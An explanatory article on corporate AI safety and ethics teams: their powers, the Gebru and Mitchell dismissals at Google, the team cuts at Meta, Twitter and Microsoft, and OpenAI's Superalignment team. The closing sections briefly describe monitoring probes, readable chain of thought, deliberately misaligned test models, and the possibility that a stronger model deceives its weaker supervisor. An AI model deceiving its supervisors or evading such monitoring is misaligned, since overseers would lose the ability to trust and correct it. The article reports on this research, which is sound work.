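# Corporate AI safety teams: their public influence, their closures and the trust placed in them

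## What corporate AI safety teams are and why outsiders look to them

A corporate AI safety team is a group that a technology company pays to find, measure or reduce the harms of its own AI systems. Its members see unreleased models, test results and internal arguments over whether a product is ready, which almost nobody else sees. When Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set up a research institute in March 2026, it wrote that the institute had "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess", frontier systems being the most capable at the time. But the people best placed to judge an AI company's risks depend on it for their salaries. Outsiders cannot inspect the models themselves, so they take as evidence what the team's members say about risk and how the company treats those members, especially when one objects, resigns or loses a post.

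Many of these teams grew out of public anger at technology companies in the late 2010s. Ben Green, who edited *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*, traces their growth to a series of scandals. In 2016, for example, reporters found that an algorithm used by criminal courts wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white ones. Companies responded by publishing principles, then set up teams and advisory boards to support them. Separately, worry about far larger harms led Elon Musk and Sam Altman to create OpenAI in 2015 as a research organisation that would, in Green's summary, mitigate the "existential threat" from AI.

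### Kinds of team and the levers they hold

Safety teams differ by task, and four kinds recur:

- Ethics teams, which many companies call responsible AI teams, deal mainly with present harms such as bias, loss of privacy and misuse. At Microsoft in 2021, an Office of Responsible AI set the company's rules for AI, while a committee named Aether advised its leaders.
- Alignment research teams try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Two of its members, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe it as the laboratory's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk.
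- Dangerous-capability teams measure what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, for instance in computer attacks or biology. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the outer limits of their abilities.
- Policy and society teams study what happens outside the laboratory. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team examines how people use AI in the real world.

Actual teams mix these kinds of work. The DeepMind team also tests for dangerous capabilities, and it helped write Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a published set of rules linking levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic combined its Frontier Red Team, its Societal Impacts team and its economists in the new institute, which had about 30 people at its launch, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*.

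A team's power depends on its means of influence, which are hard to judge from its name. Nearly every team has research and testing. Shah and Farquhar report that their group helped build probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse, into Google's Gemini models. They also believe the group persuaded much of the field that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is worth keeping readable. The probes and the papers are documented. The group's influence on opinion at other companies is harder to establish, and the only evidence for it here is the group's own account.

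Advising on a launch gives a team less influence than it might seem, and few teams can delay one. Green found that corporate ethics boards lacked the authority to veto projects. The closest study of daily practice, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms. These workers wanted their leaders to make reviews compulsory and to let ethics staff require changes before a launch. A small minority described a similar arrangement, in which a project started with a mandatory assessment and needed a committee's approval if the assessors judged the use "sensitive".

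Elsewhere, product managers could overrule the ethics staff by refusing to provide time or money. Executives above them set launch dates with investors in mind. A former engineer whom the researchers call Morgan told them that sometimes no vice-president would back the ethics team if it got in the way of a colleague's launch.

Public speech is the remaining means of influence, and companies also have considerable control over it through publication review and employment contracts. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who refused cited nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

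Their study is a limited guide to the present because it covers ethics work at large firms around 2022, before the leading AI developers adopted safety frameworks. A dangerous-capability team working under such a framework may be in a stronger position, because the company has already promised to act on certain results. Shah and Farquhar credit Google's framework with getting safeguards started well before anyone needed them. But requiring a safeguard does not settle who decides whether it is good enough.

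### Legitimacy and decoupling

Organisational sociology offers one explanation of why a company might pay for a team and then give it no power to stop anything. The explanation starts from legitimacy, which the sociologist Mark Suchman defined in 1995 as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a society's norms, values and beliefs. He later advised scholars to drop "desirable" because it invites confusion with reputation. *Organizational Legitimacy*, a 2016 review he wrote with Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, shortens the definition to the perceived appropriateness of an organisation to a social system.

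A legitimate organisation has more freedom to act because few people ask whether it should be doing what it does. Deephouse and colleagues distinguish organisations that the public accepts without much thought from those that someone has examined and found proper, those whose standing is debated, and those that people regard as illegitimate. A company building a technology that some of its own staff call dangerous invites debate about its legitimacy, and it can respond partly by pointing to its safety team.

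In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan used the term "decoupling" to describe how organisations adopt formal structures to satisfy outsiders while daily work goes on much as before. Ali and colleagues illustrate it with a head teacher who announces a reform but is seldom in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it. Either the policy never reaches daily practice, or staff carry it out faithfully but it does little to produce the intended result. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to the second failure, because harms are hard to measure and an outright sham would look like a moral failing if exposed.

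One of their interviews shows how a team can exist without influencing product launches. A director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva, ran operations that depended almost entirely on automation. His company had a fairness team, but he had never consulted it. He told them that small teams could not keep auditing every product, that each group had its own launch reviews, and that ethical problems "rarely surface". Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms to ask about such teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their own company. Six replies are far too few for a statistic, but they fit what the ethics workers reported.

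Decoupling can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Most of the ethics workers in the study found their colleagues friendly and well-meaning, and some got products changed through persuasion. One said she hardly ever used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

### Washing and bashing

Some critics think the gap between display and practice serves the company, and they call it washing. Green defines the older term, *ethics washing*, as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would force real concessions. He cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on a European Commission expert group on AI with 52 members, four of them ethicists. Metzinger's task was to draft "red lines" that AI applications should never cross, and he says industry representatives had them taken out.

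*Safetywashing* means presenting work or statements as AI safety when they do little to reduce risk. Adam Scholl proposed the word, modeled on greenwashing, in a 2022 post titled *Safetywashing*, though a reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Scholl's opening example is a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions on advertisements about them. He grants that greenwashing often does some good. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, for example, probably save a little water, whatever the hotel's motives. By the same reasoning, safety work can be useful and still mislead people about how much a company is doing.

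Researchers have since given the word a narrower meaning. In another paper called *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) describe the typical case as a company that presents a gain in its models' general ability as progress on safety, by reporting a safety score that rises with ability anyway. They add that research from a safety team often gets the label "safety" by default, whatever it contains. If they are right, a safety team is valuable to its employer partly because its name makes its research look like safety work.

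The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned of the opposite error in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). She uses *ethics bashing* to mean trivialising ethics and moral philosophy because companies have misused the vocabulary, for example by treating ethics as a mere substitute for law or as nothing more than self-interested politics. Bietti concludes in the 2021 version of the article that the companies' ethics efforts are by and large wrong, but she argues that critics who reject moral reasoning because companies abuse it lose the means of explaining what the companies have done wrong. The equivalent error with safety teams would be to dismiss a finding about a dangerous model only because the company that built the model published it.

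### Three readings of the same team

People who watch these teams tend to hold one of three views of them, and each has its own logic.

Some people see corporate safety teams as a real internal check. They reason that if a few companies are going to build very powerful AI, someone who cares about the danger has to work inside them, where the models are and where safeguards are installed or left out. Google DeepMind argues in a recruiting post for its alignment team that it is among the most likely places for AGI to be developed, so it is especially important that safeguards exist there. Rohin Shah, who heads the team, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that working out what safety research to do is less of a challenge than putting it into practice among the competing constraints of a frontier company. On this view, only insiders can put it into practice.

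Others see corporate safety teams as a cover that makes risky work acceptable. In their view, a respected team reassures regulators, recruits and customers while the company builds what it would have built anyway. Rodrigo Ochigame, who worked in an AI ethics group at MIT, wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" was part of a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies. People who fear a catastrophe from AI sometimes similarly complain that safety teams placate people who would otherwise campaign against the companies. Those who see the teams as a cover give little weight to a company's statements about safety, because the company could make them just as easily if they were false.

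A third group thinks these teams exaggerate the danger. They argue that a team will find danger if its budget and standing depend on it, and that its warnings also serve as advertising, since a product that might threaten the world must be powerful. They also suspect regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to suit the regulated companies, because a large firm can afford heavy safety requirements that would put a smaller rival out of business.

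### Telling a closure from a reorganisation

All three camps cite what happened to the teams as evidence, so the words used to describe it matter. "Dissolved" implies that a company has given something up, while "merged" and "reorganised" suggest that the work continues under another name. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. The next month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI denied it. The two sides disagreed over what to call the change but, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), agreed that responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk had gone to senior staff in existing teams. Anthropic had also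 combined teams that spring, and described this as "bringing together and expanding" them.

Four facts are more useful for settling such a case than the verb used to describe the change. The simplest is how many people did the work full time before the change and how many do it now. The number of dismissals is a poor substitute, because a company can end a team without dismissing anyone by moving its members to other duties.

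It matters more whether anyone now has any authority the old team had to delay launches or sign off on them, and the same independence from the people who want to ship. The Next Web gives arguments for and against a central safety team at OpenAI. When a single named team is responsible for the judgement, regulators and staff can hold it to account afterwards. But a central team can also become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", and specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner.

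The reporting line shows whose goals the staff now serve. Safety researchers who report to a product manager depend for promotion on someone with a launch date to meet. A team can also lose much of its influence in a reorganisation even if every member stays. Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers got things done mainly through personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. One intern in their study had three bosses in three months.

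Continued output, meaning risk assessments, test results and papers, is the easiest of the four for an outsider to observe, but it lags, because papers can keep appearing for months after the team that wrote them has broken up. A lack of output is weak evidence too, since much safety work never becomes public. Shah and Farquhar, for example, write that most of their team's work on developing safeguards is unpublished.

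## Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta, 2018 to 2023

Google set up much of its AI ethics process after a dispute with its staff. In 2018 journalists revealed that the company was developing software to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense, under a programme called Project Maven. Employees objected, Google withdrew, and in June of that year it published its AI Principles. It also set up bodies to apply them, staffed entirely by employees of Google or its parent company, Alphabet. According to 9to5Google (2019), a "responsible innovation team" made the first assessments, while a group of senior experts and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

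### An advisory council that lasted nine days

On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council at a conference in San Francisco. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), he said the council would review the company's projects and plans, and Google hoped it would help the company avoid press scandals, employee protests and legal trouble.

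In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) named the eight members of Google's council and planned four meetings that year, along with a public report on the discussions. The members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns. Google also appointed Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company working on automation and data in energy and defence, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Walker asked the members for "diverse perspectives to inform our work" but did not offer them a vote on any product.

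The council began to lose members within days. Business Insider reported that Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, resigned because he did not think the council was "the right forum" for him to do this work. On 1 April a group of employees calling itself Googlers Against Transphobia demanded that Google remove James. The Heritage Foundation had openly opposed LGBT rights, and the employees wrote that her appointment showed that Google's version of ethics "values proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people and immigrants, according to CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019). In the full letter, which Gizmodo printed, the employees also said they wanted representatives of vulnerable communities at the centre of decisions about AI.

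The press reported "hundreds" of signatures on the first day and soon more than 500. A copy listed in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) had 2,476 Google signatories. Common Dreams (2019) quoted the organisers' count of over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters.

Google ended the council on 4 April, before it had met. The company added a note to Walker's announcement saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment and that Google would find other ways of getting outside opinions. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, listed some of the matters the council would have considered, including military uses of AI and how AI could help authoritarian states. Google lost a source of outside opinion, but its internal reviewers kept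 their jobs and powers, so the cancellation didn't change who approved its products.

### The Ethical AI team and "Stochastic Parrots"

Google's research division also had an Ethical AI team, co-led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru was well known for a 2018 study that found commercial facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. Researchers elsewhere envied the team because it published work that challenged mainstream practice in AI, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

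In 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. The paper was about large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous collections of it. One of these models, BERT, already helped run Google's search engine. The paper's title compares such a model to a parrot that strings words together by probability, without knowing what they mean.

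In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues began with the carbon emissions from training language models. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for the average person. They argued that people in the Maldives or Sudan would suffer from the warming and gain little from ever larger models of English.

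"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raised concerns about training data. Text from the internet over-represents the people who write most of it, who tend to be younger and to live in rich countries. The paper used the term "documentation debt" for the problem created when a dataset is too big for anyone to describe properly. It recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could document.

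They also thought that the race for size drew money and talent away from research that might produce real understanding of language, and that readers would find meaning in fluent text that had none. The draft cited a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and the police arrested him. Language models have since become far more capable than the draft's sceptical passages suggested they could, but the points about energy and undocumented data did not depend on scepticism about what the models could do.

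Google's managers told the authors to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, explained the decision to staff in an email. Platformer published the full email, along with one Gebru had sent to colleagues, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", such as work on reducing bias and work showing that newer models used energy much more efficiently. He also wrote that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks and had submitted the paper to a conference without waiting for comments.

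The charge that the paper left out relevant research looks overstated. The published paper discusses several smaller and cheaper versions of BERT and tools for measuring energy use. The authors could have added those passages after the dispute, but MIT Technology Review obtained the earlier draft, which had 128 references. That draft also mentioned work on shrinking models and measuring bias, though it described that work as insufficient.

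Dean's side had a better case about the 284-tonne estimate. In April 2021 the computer scientist David Patterson, writing with Dean and others, calculated that it was about 88 times too high for the procedure as Google had run it. Their correction came months after the rejection, so Gebru and her co-authors could not have cited it.

The rule about notice was also less firm in practice than Dean implied in his email. Members of the Ethical AI team collected data on earlier papers and found that most approvals came just before the deadline, and 41% came after it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote on Twitter that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing it, and had sent it to more than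 30 researchers for comment. This evidence comes from Gebru and people who sympathised with her. If it is accurate, Google held this paper to a rule that it usually did not enforce.

### Resignation or dismissal

According to her email, Gebru learned of the decision at a meeting she was invited to about two and a half hours before it began. Her manager's manager told her there to retract the paper by 27 November. She later heard that her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but that she could not know who had written them. She sent a detailed reply and, by her account, received only another order to retract it.

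According to Vice, Gebru then offered to remove her name from the paper if Google was open with her about the review, and otherwise to negotiate a date to leave. Dean told staff that she had demanded the identity of everyone he and Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, had consulted, and had said she would leave if they refused. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he wrote. Gebru, who was on holiday, announced on 2 December 2020 that Google had forced her out. The company had already cut off her email account.

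Gebru and Google agree on most of the sequence of events. Gebru told Google she would leave at a later date if it did not meet her conditions, and Google rejected the conditions and ended her employment at once. Dean called this a resignation because she had raised the possibility of leaving. Gebru and her colleagues called it a firing because Google chose when she left and did not let her negotiate.

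Google also cited Gebru's email as a reason for acting quickly. She had sent it to an internal group for women and their allies, and the company reportedly found it "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Dean told staff that she had used it to urge hundreds of people to stop work on diversity programmes. Gebru did tell colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because the documents made no difference, but she advised them to work instead on holding leaders accountable and on outside pressure. She gave the Congressional Black Caucus as an example of a group that had forced technology companies to report figures.

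Google locked Mitchell out of her account in January 2021 and dismissed her on 19 February, eleven weeks after Gebru left. It said she had broken its security rules by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. News reports said she had used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about inequality at the company and about Gebru's dismissal. Google's and Mitchell's accounts could both be true, since she could have broken the rules while gathering evidence of mistreatment.

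The paper appeared at an academic conference in March 2021 under four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", whose affiliation is "The Aether". In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of slides for later talks, Bender (2021) credits Mitchell and three other collaborators whose names are missing from the published version.

### Reactions inside and outside Google

By 4 December 2020, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest. The totals later reached 2,695 employees and 4,302 others. The signatories asked Google to explain publicly what had happened and to commit to research integrity and academic freedom (Fortune, 2020).

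The Ethical AI team sent its own demands to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 16 December. Eidelson and Bergen (2020) obtained a copy, which they reported on in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. The researchers asked Google to offer Gebru a more senior post than the one she had lost and to remove Kacholia from their chain of management. They also asked for apologies from Dean and Kacholia. They wrote that their work "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests".

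Google did not bring Gebru back. In February 2021 it placed the team under another vice-president, Marian Croak. The researchers had asked for a new reporting line, but they did not choose Croak. She said that spring that Google would double its responsible AI research staff to 200.

But its researchers had less freedom over what they published. Green recounts in *Technology Ethics in Action* that Google had widened its review of papers on "sensitive topics" and told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" about its products. This was a serious loss for the team, because its main influence came through publication.

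Few of the people who signed the letter resigned. David Baker, a director who worked on user safety, and Vinesh Kannan, an engineer, left in early 2021 and cited the treatment of Gebru. Samy Bengio, the research manager who had supervised her, announced in April that he was leaving. Alex Hanna, who had sent the team's demands to Pichai, left in 2022 for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded the year before. The Alphabet Workers Union formed in January 2021 and gave Gebru's dismissal as one of its reasons.

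About two weeks after Mitchell's dismissal, a group of Google employees asked Congress to strengthen legal protection for AI researchers who speak out. According to VentureBeat, they also asked conferences to turn down sponsorship from companies that retaliate against ethics researchers, and to refuse to review papers that corporate lawyers had edited. The academic response was small but unusual. That same month the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which was publishing the paper, suspended Google's sponsorship. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic, turned down a $60,000 Google research award.

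The employees' letters of 2019 and 2020 drew similar support inside Google, with 2,476 and 2,695 signatures. Google gave way over the council but not over Gebru, most likely because the first concession was easier to make. The council was an advisory body that had never met, whereas reinstating Gebru would have meant admitting that managers had been wrong to block criticism of a technology that Google's search business relied on.

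### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

The dispute at Google centred on two people and one paper. Over the next two years, other companies cut whole teams, often during wider layoffs.

Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the team had about two dozen engineers, ethicists and other staff, who worked with product groups and outside specialists to find possible harms in new features. Meta said it was still committed to the team's goals and expected most members to do similar work elsewhere in the company, although it did not guarantee them jobs. Meta kept a separate Responsible AI team for another year.

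Twitter's cut was the most complete. The company laid off about half of its 7,500 employees on 4 November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought it. The layoffs included all but one member of Rumman Chowdhury's machine-learning ethics team, which had fewer than 20 people. Musk said he made the cuts because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

Chowdhury's team had published findings that embarrassed Twitter. In 2021 it reported that the company's photo-cropping software slightly favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter largely abandoned automatic cropping. It also helped to show that the ranking system amplified politicians on the right more than those on the left in six of the seven countries studied. Twitter's trust and safety department lost only about 15% of its staff, but it deals with abusive posts and accounts and did not do the same work as Chowdhury's team.

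Microsoft eliminated its Ethics and Society team in two steps. The team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 left around seven, and in March 2023 the company cut their jobs as part of 10,000 layoffs. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who broke the story, obtained a recording of an October meeting in which an executive said that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get the latest OpenAI models to customers quickly, and that most of the team would move into product groups.

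Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over six years. Former members of the Ethics and Society team said their job had differed from the Office's. They had shown designers how to apply the company's rules to particular products, and had written new rules where none existed.

Meta dissolved its remaining Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team dated from 2019 and had gone through layoffs and a restructuring earlier in the year. *The Information* reported that most members were moving to the group that built generative AI products and that others were joining AI infrastructure. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of its core products. It did not disclose the team's size.

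Meta and Microsoft could therefore truthfully say that people with the same skills still worked for them. Outsiders could not see how much time those people still spent on ethics after joining product groups, or whether their new managers rewarded them for it.

None of the four teams had returned under its old name by 2026. Microsoft cut its team but still has its central office, and Meta does its ethics work inside its product and AI groups. Twitter, now X, is part of Musk's AI business. Google's best-known safety research now comes from Google DeepMind.

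### What ethics workers told researchers

Researchers in two academic studies from this period asked people in such jobs how they did their work. Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics in 2022. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role, and the researchers interviewed them to learn how other staff regarded the ethics workers. One of the study's four authors worked for Google Research.

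Their central finding was decoupling, caused partly by performance measures. Technology companies set priorities using headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depend on them. An intern called James (all the names are pseudonyms) worked at a company that made its money from keeping people engaged. His team had to prove that leaving the platform alone would lose more money than slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, so the product stayed as it was. Engineers who received tools for testing fairness asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, but often no law or accepted standard set one.

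Without a required process, people had to decide for themselves whether to take the risk of raising a problem. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to discover a serious fault just before a launch someday and become a whistleblower with no protection. Sam, who had moved from a large company to a non-profit, said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky.

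Ali and colleagues argue that the risk falls most heavily on staff from marginalised groups, who may feel more obliged to speak because they have experienced discrimination. Many interviewees cited Gebru as evidence, and her case had become a warning to ethics workers at other companies. The interviewees agreed that regulation, especially with financial penalties, would make executives take the work more seriously, though some feared crude rules that would apply to every company alike.

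*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examines how the work affected products. Between February and July 2023, just after most of the cuts, Ahlawat interviewed 26 people in the United States who were doing applied AI ethics work or had done it in the previous three years. They came from eight companies, five that sold mainly to businesses and three that ran social media. The researchers excluded legal and policy staff and people who did only research, because they wanted those closest to the products. Several participants lost their jobs before the study or after their interviews.

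These workers had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Unlike a measurement, a fix can delay a launch or remove a feature that someone wants to sell. One team built a fairness measure into the system its company used to test product changes, but then struggled to get people to act on the results. Even at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, another participant had three months to work on a major launch and recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

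The same participant described a negotiation over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict some sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team, which regarded that function as one of the main attractions, kept it and accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Participants working on such products at different companies also said that their companies had already known about some of the faults that made the news after release, but had not prioritized fixing them.

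Three things helped ethics workers influence product teams. The law was the strongest, and one participant said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement among executives. Ethics workers could also present a fix as an improvement in quality, since a chatbot that insults people is a bad product. Finally, managers briefly gave them more freedom during a crisis, such as an election or a press scandal.

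Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the software term for the most basic version of a product that a company can release. Problems mostly get attention only if they fit one of the three arguments. A manager who worked on fairness told them that if a fix carried no legal risk and hurt the product's results, there was "virtually no way" to get it done. An engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team doubted that such a small share of posts would improve its main metrics.

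Formal procedures did help. In the companies with the most developed systems, product teams had to submit documents about risks before a release, and senior leaders read them closely enough to notice data that looked cherry-picked. Ethics reviewers could demand essential changes before launch and schedule less urgent ones for later versions. The teams' work was therefore more than display, but it depended heavily on particular executives, and participants knew this. One said the work could disappear "overnight". Another described a company that laid off a senior ethics employee and then informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work.

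The studies agree closely, but both have the weakness of relying on people who were willing to talk. Both research teams recruited partly through professional networks and referrals, and former employees bound by confidentiality agreements may have stayed away. Their absence could make the companies look better than they were. People with a grievance may also have been keener to take part, which would make the companies look worse. Nobody can tell from the interviews which effect is larger.

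Interviews also cannot show how often ethics advice changed a product, or whether the advice was right. A participant who lost an argument may have been wrong about the risk, and the product managers on the other side of these disputes hardly appear in either study. Because the researchers promised anonymity, readers cannot connect any story with Google or with the teams that Meta, Twitter and Microsoft closed. Internal records of launch decisions would reveal more. Ahlawat and colleagues recommend that ethics teams start keeping such a record themselves, by counting how often a product change is approved despite pushing a measure of bias past its limit.

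## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, with the goal of working out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The team, which lasted ten months, prepared for systems that did not yet exist, whereas the ethics teams at Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Meta worked mainly on products that people were already using.

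In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. The company admitted it had no way to steer such a system. At the time, developers relied largely on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a future system wrote a million lines of complicated code, human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run.

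The team planned to have AI do much of the alignment research. It wanted to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one and run it on vast amounts of computing power. To align that first system, the team would develop training methods in which AI helps people evaluate other AI. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for problems inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

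Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Most of Leike's existing alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### The promise of computing power

OpenAI stated its pledge twice in the announcement. It first said it was starting a team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later promised the same share "over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. It did not specify a number of chips or a schedule.

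The words "to date" fixed the amount at a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been a tenth of the total after one year and a fortieth after three. Some people later misremembered the promise as a bigger one. In 2024, five senators asked OpenAI about a commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources".

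It was even less clear how the 20% would be spread over the four years. A person familiar with the team told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that its members never learned how to calculate it. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), it could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly everything in the fourth.

OpenAI also did not say who would control the chips. It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but said it expected many teams to contribute. The company could therefore argue that alignment work by other teams counted towards the computing power it had pledged, although most readers would have assumed that the new team was getting it. The pledge had seemed more credible than a general statement of concern because chips were scarce and expensive, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it.

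### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In December 2023, the team published its best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to study the supervision of superhuman AI before any existed, so they replaced the human supervisor with a weak AI model and tested how well it could train a much stronger one.

The experiment had three steps:

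1. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those flawed labels.
3. They trained the same kind of large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated the "performance gap recovered", which is the large model's improvement over its weak supervisor divided by the largest improvement possible:

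(large model with weak labels − small model) ÷ (large model with correct labels − small model)

If the small model scores 60% and the large model scores 90% with correct labels but 75% with weak labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap. Recovering none of the gap, a score of zero, would mean that the large model had done no better than its supervisor.

A large model has already learned a great deal from the text it was first trained on. The researchers hoped that the weak labels would merely indicate which task to do, and that the model would use what it had already learned to do it well. If it instead learned to copy its teacher's mistakes, its score could be near zero.

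This worked to some extent on 22 sets of language questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The researchers then changed the training to reward the large model for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

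The results were worse on other tasks. On chess puzzles, the smallest supervisors produced almost no gain, although training in stages helped, with each model supervising a slightly larger one. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This was the most worrying result, because companies use such predictions to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

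The researchers also acknowledged that their experiment differed from the real problem. A future system might be much better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also learned from text by people who could do these tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. None of the tasks tested what would happen if the stronger model tried to deceive its supervisor.

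Other researchers took up the team's method, although it was a long way from a solution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical limits on how well the strong model can do, which depend heavily on the quality of the weak one. It also supports the original experiments' finding that a strong model trained for too long on the weak model's labels starts to copy their mistakes.

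### From the board crisis to the closure

On 17 November 2023, a few weeks before the paper appeared, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications. Sutskever sat on the board, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. According to a letter by two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), Reuters reported at the time that the directors' concerns included selling new advances before understanding the consequences.

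Many employees signed an open letter threatening to leave and work with Altman elsewhere. Fast Company Middle East noted that Leike's name was not on it. Sutskever then wrote that he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI replaced three of the four directors who had voted to remove him.

Sutskever lost his board seat and never went back to work, although he did not formally leave OpenAI for another six months. According to some reports, he led the team remotely during this time. Kahn's sources denied this, saying he no longer had access to the team's work. They also said he had been the only team member with enough influence inside the company to win arguments over computing power.

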